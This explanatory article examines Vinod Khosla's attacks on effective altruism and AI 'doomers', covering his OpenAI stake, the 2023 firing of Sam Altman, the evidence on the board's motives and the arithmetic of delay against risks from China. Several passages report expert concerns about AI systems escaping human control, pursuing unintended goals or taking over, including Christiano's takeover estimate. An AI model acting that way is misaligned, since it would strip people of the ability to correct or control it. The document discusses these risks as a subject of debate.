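# Vinod Khosla's criticism of effective altruism and AI doomerism

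## Khosla, OpenAI and the people he criticizes

Vinod Khosla is an Indian-American venture capitalist whose firm was the first venture capital firm to invest in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Since November 2023 he has argued publicly against people who warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity. He calls effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, a "religion", and says it misled the OpenAI directors who fired chief executive Sam Altman that month. He also argues that "doomers", his word for people who expect catastrophe from AI, fear the wrong danger, and that the West should worry more about losing the AI race to China.

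The criticism drew attention partly because Khosla offered a reason for the firing within days, when OpenAI's directors had given almost none. It also did so because he had so much money at stake, a point his opponents still raise. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, once attributed Khosla's distrust of freely downloadable AI models to his OpenAI investment, and Khosla replied that the investment has no effect on his opinions, according to The Free Press Journal's *'My Investment In OpenAI Has No Impact On My Opinions'*.

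### Khosla's career and his bet on OpenAI

Khosla came to the United States from India as a student in 1976. In 1982 he co-founded Sun Microsystems, which sold networked workstations and servers, and he ran it until 1984. Two years later he joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. His best-known deal there was Juniper Networks, a maker of internet routers. The firm invested about $3 million in Juniper and made about $7 billion. Such returns shape how venture investors think about risk, because one of them pays for many total losses. In 2004 he founded his own firm, Khosla Ventures, which was an early backer of the payments company Square and the delivery companies DoorDash and Instacart.

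In 2019 Khosla Ventures invested $50 million in OpenAI at a valuation of $1 billion. *OpenAI’s original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026) describes OpenAI at the time as a nonprofit with no clear commercial model. Khosla has said that this was twice as large as any other first investment he had made in 40 years. In a Fortune interview, *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026), he said that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had promised the organization $1 billion but withdrew because he wanted control, and that Altman had nowhere else to turn. Khosla added that he had not been privy to those disputes. *‘He wanted to be CEO’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Musk's different account, in which he gave roughly $38 million and later sued, alleging that Altman had betrayed the nonprofit mission.

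As Khosla remembers it, China was already part of his reasoning. The Chinese company Baidu had opened a laboratory near Google's headquarters and was hiring away Google's AI researchers, and he thought the West needed another serious AI effort. He also sent his investors a letter of apology, the only one in the firm's history, admitting how foolhardy the deal looked.

The $50 million reportedly bought 5% of OpenAI. Lazarus wrote in March 2026 that the stake was probably worth billions. OpenAI's valuation has risen since then, reportedly reaching $1.25 trillion in a November 2026 funding round (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). An undiluted 5% would be worth $62.5 billion at that valuation, but this is a ceiling, because OpenAI has issued a great deal of new equity since 2019, which shrinks the share of early holders. The success has also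 helped Khosla's firm, which was in talks in July 2026 to raise up to $5.5 billion for new funds, its largest sum ever (Dina, 2026, *Khosla Ventures is raising up to $5.5bn, its biggest ever*).

### A nonprofit board in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Building such systems turned out to need far more computing power than donors would pay for, so in March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" partnership under the nonprofit that would take investors' money (OpenAI, 2019).

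First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, or $5 billion for Khosla Ventures, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. All investors signed an agreement that the partnership's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

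*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by the nonprofit law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), traces the chain of companies through which the nonprofit exercised control. The nonprofit owned and controlled a small company that mattered only because it was the general partner, with the power to manage the partnership in which early investors and employees held their stakes. The same small company managed another subsidiary, in which Microsoft, by far the largest investor, held a minority interest. The nonprofit's board therefore governed every layer, including those that outsiders had paid for.

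In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive, and shareholders can vote the directors out or sue them. A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes, and the Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) explains that generally only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. OpenAI's directors did not need the investors' consent to dismiss Altman, and they had no legal duty to protect the value of the investors' stakes.

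Khosla told an audience in December 2023 that OpenAI's governance had made the deal "almost impossible to diligence", meaning to vet as investors normally would. In a profile published the same day, he conceded that his firm had invested without discussing that the nonprofit board, not Altman, was in charge. He had trusted his relationship with Altman. *Vinod Khosla details how much his venture firm had on the line* (Mathews, 2023) quotes him as saying, "I probably should have worried about it. But I didn't."

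### The board episode, 17 to 29 November 2023

OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, so a removal took five votes. Three members left during the year, which lowered the requirement to four. The six directors in November were Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three people from outside the company. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Together, Sutskever and the three outsiders had enough votes to remove another director.

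On Friday 17 November, the directors asked Altman to join a video call at noon, without Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. Sutskever then called Brockman to say he had lost his board seat but could keep his job. Brockman resigned that evening (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*), and three senior researchers followed him. In a public statement, OpenAI (2023) named Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. It said it had fired Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in their work. The statement mentioned OpenAI's mission but no dispute about safety, and it included no example of Altman's lack of candor. OpenAI declined to give one when reporters asked.

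On Saturday, investors began to press for Altman's return. Microsoft, which had learned of the firing only shortly before the public did, reportedly wanted him reinstated, as did the investment firms Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global. The directors discussed his return and, by some accounts, agreed in principle to resign, but did not do so by the deadline. Altman and Brockman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. The board instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. Nadella responded by offering Altman, Brockman and their colleagues a new research group at Microsoft.

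That offer gave OpenAI's staff leverage, because they now had somewhere else to work. On Monday 20 November employees circulated a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Of about 770 employees, 745 eventually signed it, including Sutskever, who publicly apologized for his part in the firing. The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, reported it when it was already Wednesday on the East Coast, so accounts date Altman's return to either day.

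Altman formally resumed his post on 29 November (Metz, 2023, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*). Of the four directors who had voted him out, only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat at that point, but Altman did in March 2024. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, and OpenAI promised an independent review of the affair and hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it.

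The investors had no vote, but the directors still reversed themselves within five days. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the reversal to "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits. OpenAI's founders had shielded the board from shareholders, but the company could not run without its engineers or Microsoft's computers. The engineers also had money at stake, because a pending sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz remarked that the protest letter might have meant more if its signatories had not stood to profit from that valuation. Employees could also have signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at a board that would not explain itself, and the signatures alone don't show which motives they had. Khosla had a clear financial interest in Altman's return. Mathews wrote that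 the venture investors' shares could easily have become worthless if Altman had stayed away and the staff had walked out.

OpenAI has since changed its structure, but its nonprofit still controls the business, the arrangement that put Khosla's money at risk. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a reorganization in October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public mission alongside its shareholders' returns. Investors now hold ordinary stock, which rises in value with the company, instead of capped stakes. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the corporation, appoints its directors and can replace them at any time. The foundation's board includes Altman, D'Angelo and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher known for describing how AI systems that seek influence might take control.

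### Effective altruists, doomers and accelerationists

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford and people in finance and technology who wanted to know which charities achieved the most per dollar. Much of its work is unrelated to computers. GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, directs donations to programs such as malaria nets and vitamin A supplements for children in poor countries. It estimates that a few thousand dollars given to these programs can save a life. Many effective altruists work only on global health, and others on the treatment of farm animals.

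Some effective altruists give priority to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. They reason that extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing, so even a small reduction in its probability could outweigh very large benefits in the present. Their worry about AI is that a system more capable than its makers would be difficult to control. It might pursue the goal it was given without regard for anything else people value, or it might develop goals that nobody intended. Alignment work tries to prevent this by making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. These ideas have influence within the industry. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, created a trust with the power to elect a majority of the company's directors, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes the first five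 trustees as largely aligned with effective altruism.

"Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing or permanently disempowering humanity. It covers a wide range of opinion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger for more than two decades, argued in *Time* in March 2023 that a pause would not be enough and that AI development should stop altogether. That month the blogger Scott Alexander, who also takes the risk seriously, explained in an essay why he was less of a doomer than some. "Safety advocates" is a more neutral term for people who want AI development constrained or slowed where needed to reduce catastrophic risk. Many of them put the chance of disaster well below 50%.

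Not everyone who worries about AI is an effective altruist. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, became worried only after decades of building neural networks. In May 2023 both signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Criticizing effective altruism for its habits of thought or its influence on OpenAI's board therefore does little to weaken the case for worrying about AI. Someone could also reject that case and still support other effective altruist causes, such as buying malaria nets.

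Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the opposite view, that AI should be developed as fast as possible because its benefits far outweigh its dangers. The name is a play on effective altruism. The idea spread on Twitter from 2022, mostly through pseudonymous accounts, and its followers tend to regard regulation and delay as the real threat to human welfare. During the board episode, many commentators described the directors as doomers and Altman as the accelerationists' champion. That description fit Altman poorly, since he had signed the extinction statement six months before the board fired him.

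## The charge that effective altruism misled OpenAI's board

On 15 November 2023, two days before the firing, the journalist Eric Newcomer asked Khosla on stage at an AI conference whether OpenAI's nonprofit structure had worried him. Khosla answered that "people get hung up on structure" and said this was the wrong way to look at a plan to change the world. In the same conversation, recorded in Newcomer's *Two Titans on the Future of AI* (2023), he called talk of sentient AI "nonsensical" and complained about academics "who have nothing to do but be academic". He therefore had a low opinion of worries about existential risk before the firing put his shares in danger, and afterwards he added an accusation against particular people.

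### From "religion" to "religious bigots"

The Information, a technology news site, published Khosla's op-ed on 20 November 2023, while Altman was still out of his job. Most of it is behind a paywall, but Slashdot's *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of AI* reproduced long extracts. Khosla wrote that "the wrong boards can damage companies" and that "fancy titles", such as Helen Toner's at Georgetown University, can give directors a false sense of understanding how entrepreneurs innovate. He wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication" could have set back the benefits of AI.

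The word "misapplication" could mean that effective altruism is a faith, or that the directors had applied a reasonable idea badly. Khosla was blunter on 12 December, at a Fortune conference in San Francisco, where he blamed "misinformed board members applying the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions". Robison (2023) reported in *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk of sentient…* that Reid Hoffman, another early investor in OpenAI, called the firing "a failure of board governance" at the same event. Like Khosla, Hoffman was glad to have Altman back, but he criticized the directors without mentioning their beliefs.

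Khosla gave the NZ Herald a rather different explanation that month. He again blamed effective altruism, enacted by "rogue board members", but he also said, "They personally didn't like Sam. There's nothing high-minded about what they did." These explanations are hard to reconcile, because people who act on a religion generally think they are doing something high-minded, and a personal grudge would be enough to explain what the board did. Mathews had asked him on 1 December whether he had learned anything new about the board's reasons, and Khosla said he couldn't talk about it.

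Khosla used his harshest words in August 2024, long after Altman's return, in an interview that TIME published on 22 September. He recalled being "very vocal" about the need to remove the "EA nuts", whom he also called "religious bigots". He added that humanity has to manage the risks it faces, but should not give up the benefits of powerful technologies to do so (Rajvanshi, 2024, *Why Vinod Khosla Is All In on AI*).

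Khosla claims that the directors were effective altruists, that their belief led them to fire Altman, that the firing endangered enormous benefits, and that effective altruism works like a religion rather than like reasoning. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### The directors' ties to the movement

Two of the four directors who voted against Altman had close ties to effective altruism. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023), an opinion piece that largely shared Khosla's view, listed these ties. Tasha McCauley sat on the UK board of the Centre for Effective Altruism with William MacAskill, a founder of the movement. Toner had spoken at effective altruist conferences and had worked at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on AI risk. Both women were also directors of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of an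 Oxford institute that studied existential risk. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, previously held Toner's seat on OpenAI's board, which he obtained when the foundation gave OpenAI $30 million.

In the week of the firing, an OpenAI spokesman told the technology site VentureBeat that none of the company's directors were effective altruists. That is hard to believe of McCauley unless the spokesman meant only that she did not use the label. Effective altruism has no membership list. Many people had also stopped using the name after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's biggest donors, turned out to have committed fraud.

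Khosla's description fits the other two directors much less well. The Daily Beast claimed that all the directors had links to the movement, but it gave none for Adam D'Angelo. For Ilya Sutskever, it cited his belief that AI could threaten humanity's existence and a report that he had burned a wooden effigy representing an AI with the wrong goals. That shows he was worried about AI, as many people outside effective altruism are. Axios' *How OpenAI is testing tech's shibboleths* (2023) said that "much of" the board held the movement's longtermist philosophy, which gives great weight to the far future. But a removal took four votes, so McCauley and Toner needed the support of Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, neither of whom owed his position to effective altruism.

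### Why the board fired Altman

By the time Khosla wrote his op-ed, an OpenAI executive had told staff that the firing was not a response to malfeasance, and reporters were describing a dispute about how fast to commercialize AI. The Daily Beast inferred that if there had been no misconduct, the cause must have been ideology. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, was angrier but more careful, and began his attack with a condition, "If this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup" (a "decel" is someone who wants AI slowed down). Fortune (2023) quoted him and noted that it was hard to know how much effective altruism had contributed. One Slashdot reader who replied to Khosla thought it was pointless to choose a side before the details came out.

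The first evidence against Khosla's explanation came from Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive. Shear wrote on X on 20 November that he had checked the board's reasoning before he took the job, and the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Shear was very worried about AI and had said that September that he would cut the pace of development from a ten to a two. He therefore had no obvious reason to hide a motive he would have shared. But he was trying to calm a company in revolt, and he had learned the board's reasons from the directors themselves.

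In March 2024, OpenAI announced the result of the review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. The review attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown of trust between him and the board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI published a summary but not the full report. The summary is the most direct evidence against Khosla's account, and it comes from the side he supported. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who oversaw the review as OpenAI's new directors, had reason to show that their predecessors had acted foolishly, and a finding of ideological panic would have helped them do so.

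In May 2024, Toner said that for years Altman had withheld information from the directors, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied to them. According to Fortune (2024), she complained that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and had lied to other directors to push her off the board after she published a paper he disliked. The AI critic Gary Marcus thought these complaints were about "trust, not safety", and pointed out in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that Toner had never said OpenAI's latest model was about to kill everyone.

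Taylor and Summers replied in *The Economist* that they did not accept this version of events. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, and that the model behind it had already been available for more than eight months. They also said they had dealt with Altman almost daily for six months and found him "highly forthcoming". Their point about ChatGPT is fair, because a product that few people at OpenAI expected to matter might not have seemed worth reporting to the board. But it does not address what Toner said about the safety processes. Their six months with Altman also came just after he had been fired and reinstated, so they are weak evidence of how he behaved in the years before.

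More evidence came out in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman went to trial. Toner testified that there was "no single cause" and described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. Sutskever, who had described his complaints in a 2025 deposition, told the court that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The resulting dossier was 52 pages long.

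The most specific allegation came from Mira Murati, who had no vote on OpenAI's board. Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting…*, Murati said no when asked under oath whether he was telling the truth.

Altman disputed all this. He told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Musk's lawyers also had an interest in making Altman look dishonest, since Musk owns a rival AI company and wanted OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit undone. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it was ruling on his claims against the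 company and did not have to decide whether the directors had been right about Altman.

Nearly everyone with direct knowledge says that the directors fired Altman because they no longer trusted him. They disagree about whether he deserved it and how much safety concerns contributed. WilmerHale excluded product safety as a cause, but several witnesses linked safety to the loss of trust. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* quotes Sutskever's description of Altman's conduct as "not conducive to safe AGI". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported McCauley's testimony that the directors' doubts about their oversight grew just as the stakes for AI safety were about to get "a lot higher".

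These accounts are compatible if fear of AI made the directors less willing to tolerate a chief executive they did not believe. A director who thinks a product could be catastrophic will care more than other directors about being misinformed on its safety checks. This is probably the best version of Khosla's claim, and it may be true, but it is much weaker than what he said. It makes effective altruism one reason two directors took alleged dishonesty so seriously, but it does not answer the allegations themselves, which Khosla hardly addressed in his 2023 and 2024 statements. His remark that the directors "personally didn't like Sam" is closer to WilmerHale's finding than anything he said about religion.

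### Founders, directors and what was at stake

Khosla's argument about competence is better. He wrote in the op-ed that the best companies are those led by their founders, because founders "put everything on the line", and that "the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones". On this view, directors who have never built a company are likely to mistake the normal disorder of a fast-growing business for something sinister, and to misjudge what holds the business together. The staff revolt showed that OpenAI's directors had misjudged the latter. McCauley testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Greg Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup"; the directors had no comparable story to tell them.

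The facts fit Khosla's theory of founders less well. Three of the four directors came from technology companies, and one of them, Sutskever, was a founder of OpenAI who had worked with Altman for years. If founders understand their companies best, Sutskever's 52 pages should carry considerable weight. The theory doesn't show whom to believe when two founders disagree about whether one of them is honest. A Slashdot reader also objected, saying Khosla should tell his theory to SoftBank, the Japanese investor that lost billions on Adam Neumann's office-rental company WeWork.

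Treating founders as a good bet on average has a further problem. In his November interview, Khosla justified the OpenAI investment by the usual venture capital arithmetic, in which one hundredfold success pays for many failures. That works because investors can lose only what they put in. But a founder's mistakes can also harm people who never invested, and OpenAI had given its nonprofit board control because it thought AI might cause such harm. The arithmetic is a reasonable guide for someone who, like Khosla, considers that danger negligible, but someone who doesn't will want a board that can dismiss even a brilliant founder.

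Khosla said the firing put at risk "free doctors for everyone" and nearly free tutors for every child. He told the NZ Herald that academics in "ivory towers" forget the three billion people who lack primary care, education for their children or access to justice. This moral argument is serious. If AI can provide medical care to people who have none, more people will die with every year of delay, and those who demand caution should have to count those deaths. Effective altruists often reason about charity in this way, so they should find the argument appealing.

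But it depends on OpenAI's collapse causing a long delay, which is doubtful. Because of Microsoft's job offer, much of the work would have continued under another owner. Khosla told TIME that Google, Meta and Anthropic would have state-of-the-art models too. A few months' disruption at one of four leading developers would have done real harm, but far less than the loss of AI doctors. The company ended up losing little, and within a month Khosla said it was "much better off" than before.

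The employees' protest letter is some evidence for Khosla's fear that the directors would have let the company go under. It accused them of saying that destroying OpenAI could be "consistent with its mission". The directors of a charity have to be able to imagine circumstances in which closing its business would serve its purpose, even if that sounds like fanaticism to an investor. But OpenAI's directors never made a public case that those circumstances existed in November 2023.

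### Religion or reasoning

Khosla has not explained in detail what makes effective altruism a religion. He contrasts it with "rational decisions", which suggests he means a fixed belief that overrides evidence. He has since used the word "religion" against politicians too, so it looks more like his general term for convictions he considers irrational.

The political scientist Henry Farrell made the comparison more carefully in *What OpenAI shares with Scientology* (2023), published the day after Khosla's op-ed. The essay describes the OpenAI affair as a fight between "God and Money". It traces fears of superhuman AI to the Singularity, a science-fiction idea in which machines improve themselves so quickly that the human future becomes unpredictable. Online "rationalists" around Eliezer Yudkowsky then developed this idea into a large body of argument about how humans might create a godlike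 intelligence and what it might do to them. Farrell sees effective altruism as partly a product of that culture and calls the whole a "quasi-religious movement".

Farrell concedes that most people who work on existential risk are probably not true believers. He thinks the doctrine can persist anyway, because most of the field's funding and jobs favor it, and even newcomers who doubt it will find it easiest to work within it. This explanation is more plausible than Khosla's, and outsiders can check it: if it is right, a few donors should pay for most of the research. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, has traced more than $1 billion of funding for work on existential risk to a small group of donors linked to effective altruism.

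Farrell's essay, however, gives Khosla only limited support. It does not mention him, and it criticizes the people he admires just as harshly. Farrell argues that the leaders of AI companies took their hopes from the same source as their fears, and he remarks that people have "an enormous capacity" to sincerely believe what suits them. He was writing about Altman, but the remark applies to investors too. Farrell also thought slowing AI down would be good, although he considered the rationalists' reasons weird.

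Effective altruists have mostly answered the charge by pointing to what they have done. About a week after Altman's return, Scott Alexander published *In Continued Defense of Effective Altruism*, a reply to the movement's critics in general. He complained that they seemed to remember only two of its acts, supporting Bankman-Fried and bungling the OpenAI coup, and credited it with saving about 200,000 lives, largely through global health programs. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular newsletter about effective altruism, made a similar point in November 2025. He was responding to David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, who had blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public distrust of the technology. Adelstein joked that he would like to see the cult that does altruism effectively and saves 50,000 lives a year (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*).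 The replies that do name Khosla are mainly comments such as those on Slashdot, and most of them attack his financial motive. One Slashdot reader correctly objected that a profit motive "doesn't make him wrong".

Churches also save lives, so saving lives does not settle whether a movement is a religion. Effective altruists have a stronger defense in how they choose health programs. Researchers can run a trial of malaria nets and count the deaths, and effective altruists can fund something else if the results disappoint, so this work does not rely on faith. Human extinction cannot be tested in a trial. Arguments about AI risk have to rely on theory, the behavior of present systems and expert judgment, so shared assumptions can go unchallenged for longer. Khosla's accusation is therefore more plausible about AI than about charity, although a trial cannot test his own estimate that the danger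 is tiny either. Adelstein gave a better answer than his joke when he told Fortune that even AI developers put the chance of extinction at a few percent, and that a risk is not less serious because rich people agree that it is serious.

The directors' behavior also fits poorly with the comparison to fanatics. Sutskever, who had burned the effigy, reversed his position within three days, and the others gave in soon after, although they had a legal right to stay and could have held out longer.

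The clearest concession from the movement's side came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the largest donors to work on existential risk. He told the news site Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. He and Khosla agree that the OpenAI arrangement failed, but Khosla's remedy is to trust founders. Toner and McCauley, by contrast, argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies cannot be left to govern themselves, and they took Altman's return to the board as a bad sign for OpenAI's attempt to do so. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reports that OpenAI's new board rejected their account of the firing but agreed that AI needs effective regulation.

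## The argument that doomers fear the wrong danger

Khosla's case against the doomers does not depend on what OpenAI's directors believed. The fullest version is Khosla's 2024 essay, *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, and he returned to it in his slides of May 2025, which have the same title. He does not set the argument out in steps, but it amounts to this:

- AI could drive humanity to extinction, but this is unlikely.
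- The bigger danger is that China wins the AI race and uses its lead to dominate other countries.
- Slowing down in the West makes that more probable, and a treaty could not slow China as well, because nobody could check whether China was complying.
- An AI clever enough to be dangerous would understand its instructions, and many different AIs would not all turn on humanity at once.
- Delay denies doctors and tutors to people who have neither.

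### The size of the risk

At the Fortune conference in December 2023, Robison reported, Khosla said sentient AI was about as likely to kill humanity as an asteroid was. He called the risk "sort of not worthy of a conversation" and said the risk from China was "orders of magnitude" higher.

He sounds more worried in the essay, where he calls a "sentient, independent, malevolent AI" "probably the most significant threat AI poses" and accepts that AI might escape human control very quickly. Yet he also counts this threat among "the small risks" and repeats the asteroid comparison. These statements are compatible if he means that the worst thing AI could do is also improbable. His argument would then depend heavily on how improbable it is, and he gives no figure.

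Asteroids are a poor comparison, because astronomers know the odds of a catastrophic impact fairly well, and those odds are tiny. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of effective altruism's founders, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that an asteroid or comet had about a one in a million chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century. His estimate for AI with the wrong goals was one in ten, 100,000 times higher. But the AI figure is only Ord's judgment, and he belongs to the movement Khosla is attacking.

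AI researchers in general are less worried than Ord, but they rate the danger far above that of an asteroid strike, Khosla's comparison. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them, and 1,321 answered a question about the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very high answers. In a newer survey, more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, as Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. Researchers who thought the danger comparable to an asteroid strike probably wouldn't want that, although some who favored a slowdown may have had other harms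 in mind.

These numbers are estimates, not measurements. Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. Individual estimates collected in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from below 0.01%, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the survey question to 241 language models, but their answers add little because the models learned from what people had already written. Khosla is entitled to side with LeCun, but he needs to give reasons for disagreeing with most of the field.

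Khosla supports his view partly by citing Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, as experts who think the problem is manageable.

Russell proposes that we stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask them. It also has a reason to let them switch it off, since their trying to do so suggests it was about to do something they would dislike. Khosla says this makes it "improbable for AI to go rogue", though he adds that success is not guaranteed and more research is needed. But Russell wrote *Human Compatible* (2019) because he thinks the usual way of building AI is dangerous, and the leading developers have not adopted the design he wants to replace it. Russell also signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training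 the most powerful systems, and the statement on extinction risk from AI that May.

Khosla's summary of Christiano is accurate but incomplete. Christiano does think alignment is solvable, and he helped invent the training method that Khosla cites as progress, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* also lists him at 46%, his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Both figures were public when Khosla wrote. Christiano has since become more alarmed, and in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

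### The arithmetic of delay

Khosla accuses the doomers of "errant risk/reward arithmetic" but doesn't do the arithmetic himself. Suppose, to use a made-up number, that delaying AI by a year would cause 10 million deaths, mostly from illnesses that AI doctors would have caught. Extinction would kill all of the roughly 8.2 billion people now alive. Counting only those people, the delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by 10 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.12 percentage points.

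Ten million is probably generous to Khosla. His own figure is 6 million lives a year. It comes from an article in *The Lancet* about twenty years earlier, which found that better primary care could prevent 63% of child deaths in the 42 countries where most of them occurred. Child deaths have roughly halved since then. About 5 million children under five now die each year from all causes, so his figure exceeds that total, though AI doctors would presumably save adults too. Many of the children need vaccines, mosquito nets or clean water, which a free diagnosis does not supply.

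Delaying the most advanced models by a year is also not the same as delaying medicine by a year, because existing models would still be available and clinics take time to adopt anything. Khosla himself writes that adoption may be slower than the technology allows. His slides call "doomtalk" a "first-world luxury" when "people need doctors". That is a fair complaint against anyone who wants to keep present systems away from patients, but it has less force against someone who wants to delay the next generation of models.

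If the risk from AI matched Ord's figure for asteroids, it would be 0.0001%. Removing all of it would do about 1/1,200 as much good as the delay is assumed to do harm, and Khosla would win the argument without mentioning China. At the survey's median of 5%, the delay would have to remove only about a fortieth of the risk. It might not do even that, because a year's delay helps only if researchers learn something during it that makes AI safer.

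China changes the sum. If slowing down raises the chance of Chinese dominance, the delay has to cut extinction risk by a further amount, equal to the rise in that chance multiplied by how bad dominance would be compared with extinction. All the numbers in this table are invented for illustration:

| Case | Rise in chance of Chinese dominance | Badness compared with extinction | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
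|---|---|---|---|
| The US and China slow down together | 0 points | any | 0.12 points |
| The US slows down alone and keeps most of its lead | 5 points | one tenth | 0.62 points |
| The US slows down alone and loses its lead | 20 points | one half | 10.12 points |

For someone who puts extinction risk at 5%, it is easy to justify the US and China slowing down together. If the US slowed down alone but kept most of its lead, the delay would have to remove about an eighth of the risk to be worthwhile, which is arguable. If the US lost its lead, no delay could be worthwhile, because it would have to remove more than the entire risk. So two people could agree about the danger of AI and still disagree about slowing down because they disagree about China. Anyone who also counts future generations will consider extinction much worse than these figures assume, and will need a smaller cut in risk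 to justify accepting Chinese dominance, unless that dominance would last forever.

### China and the race

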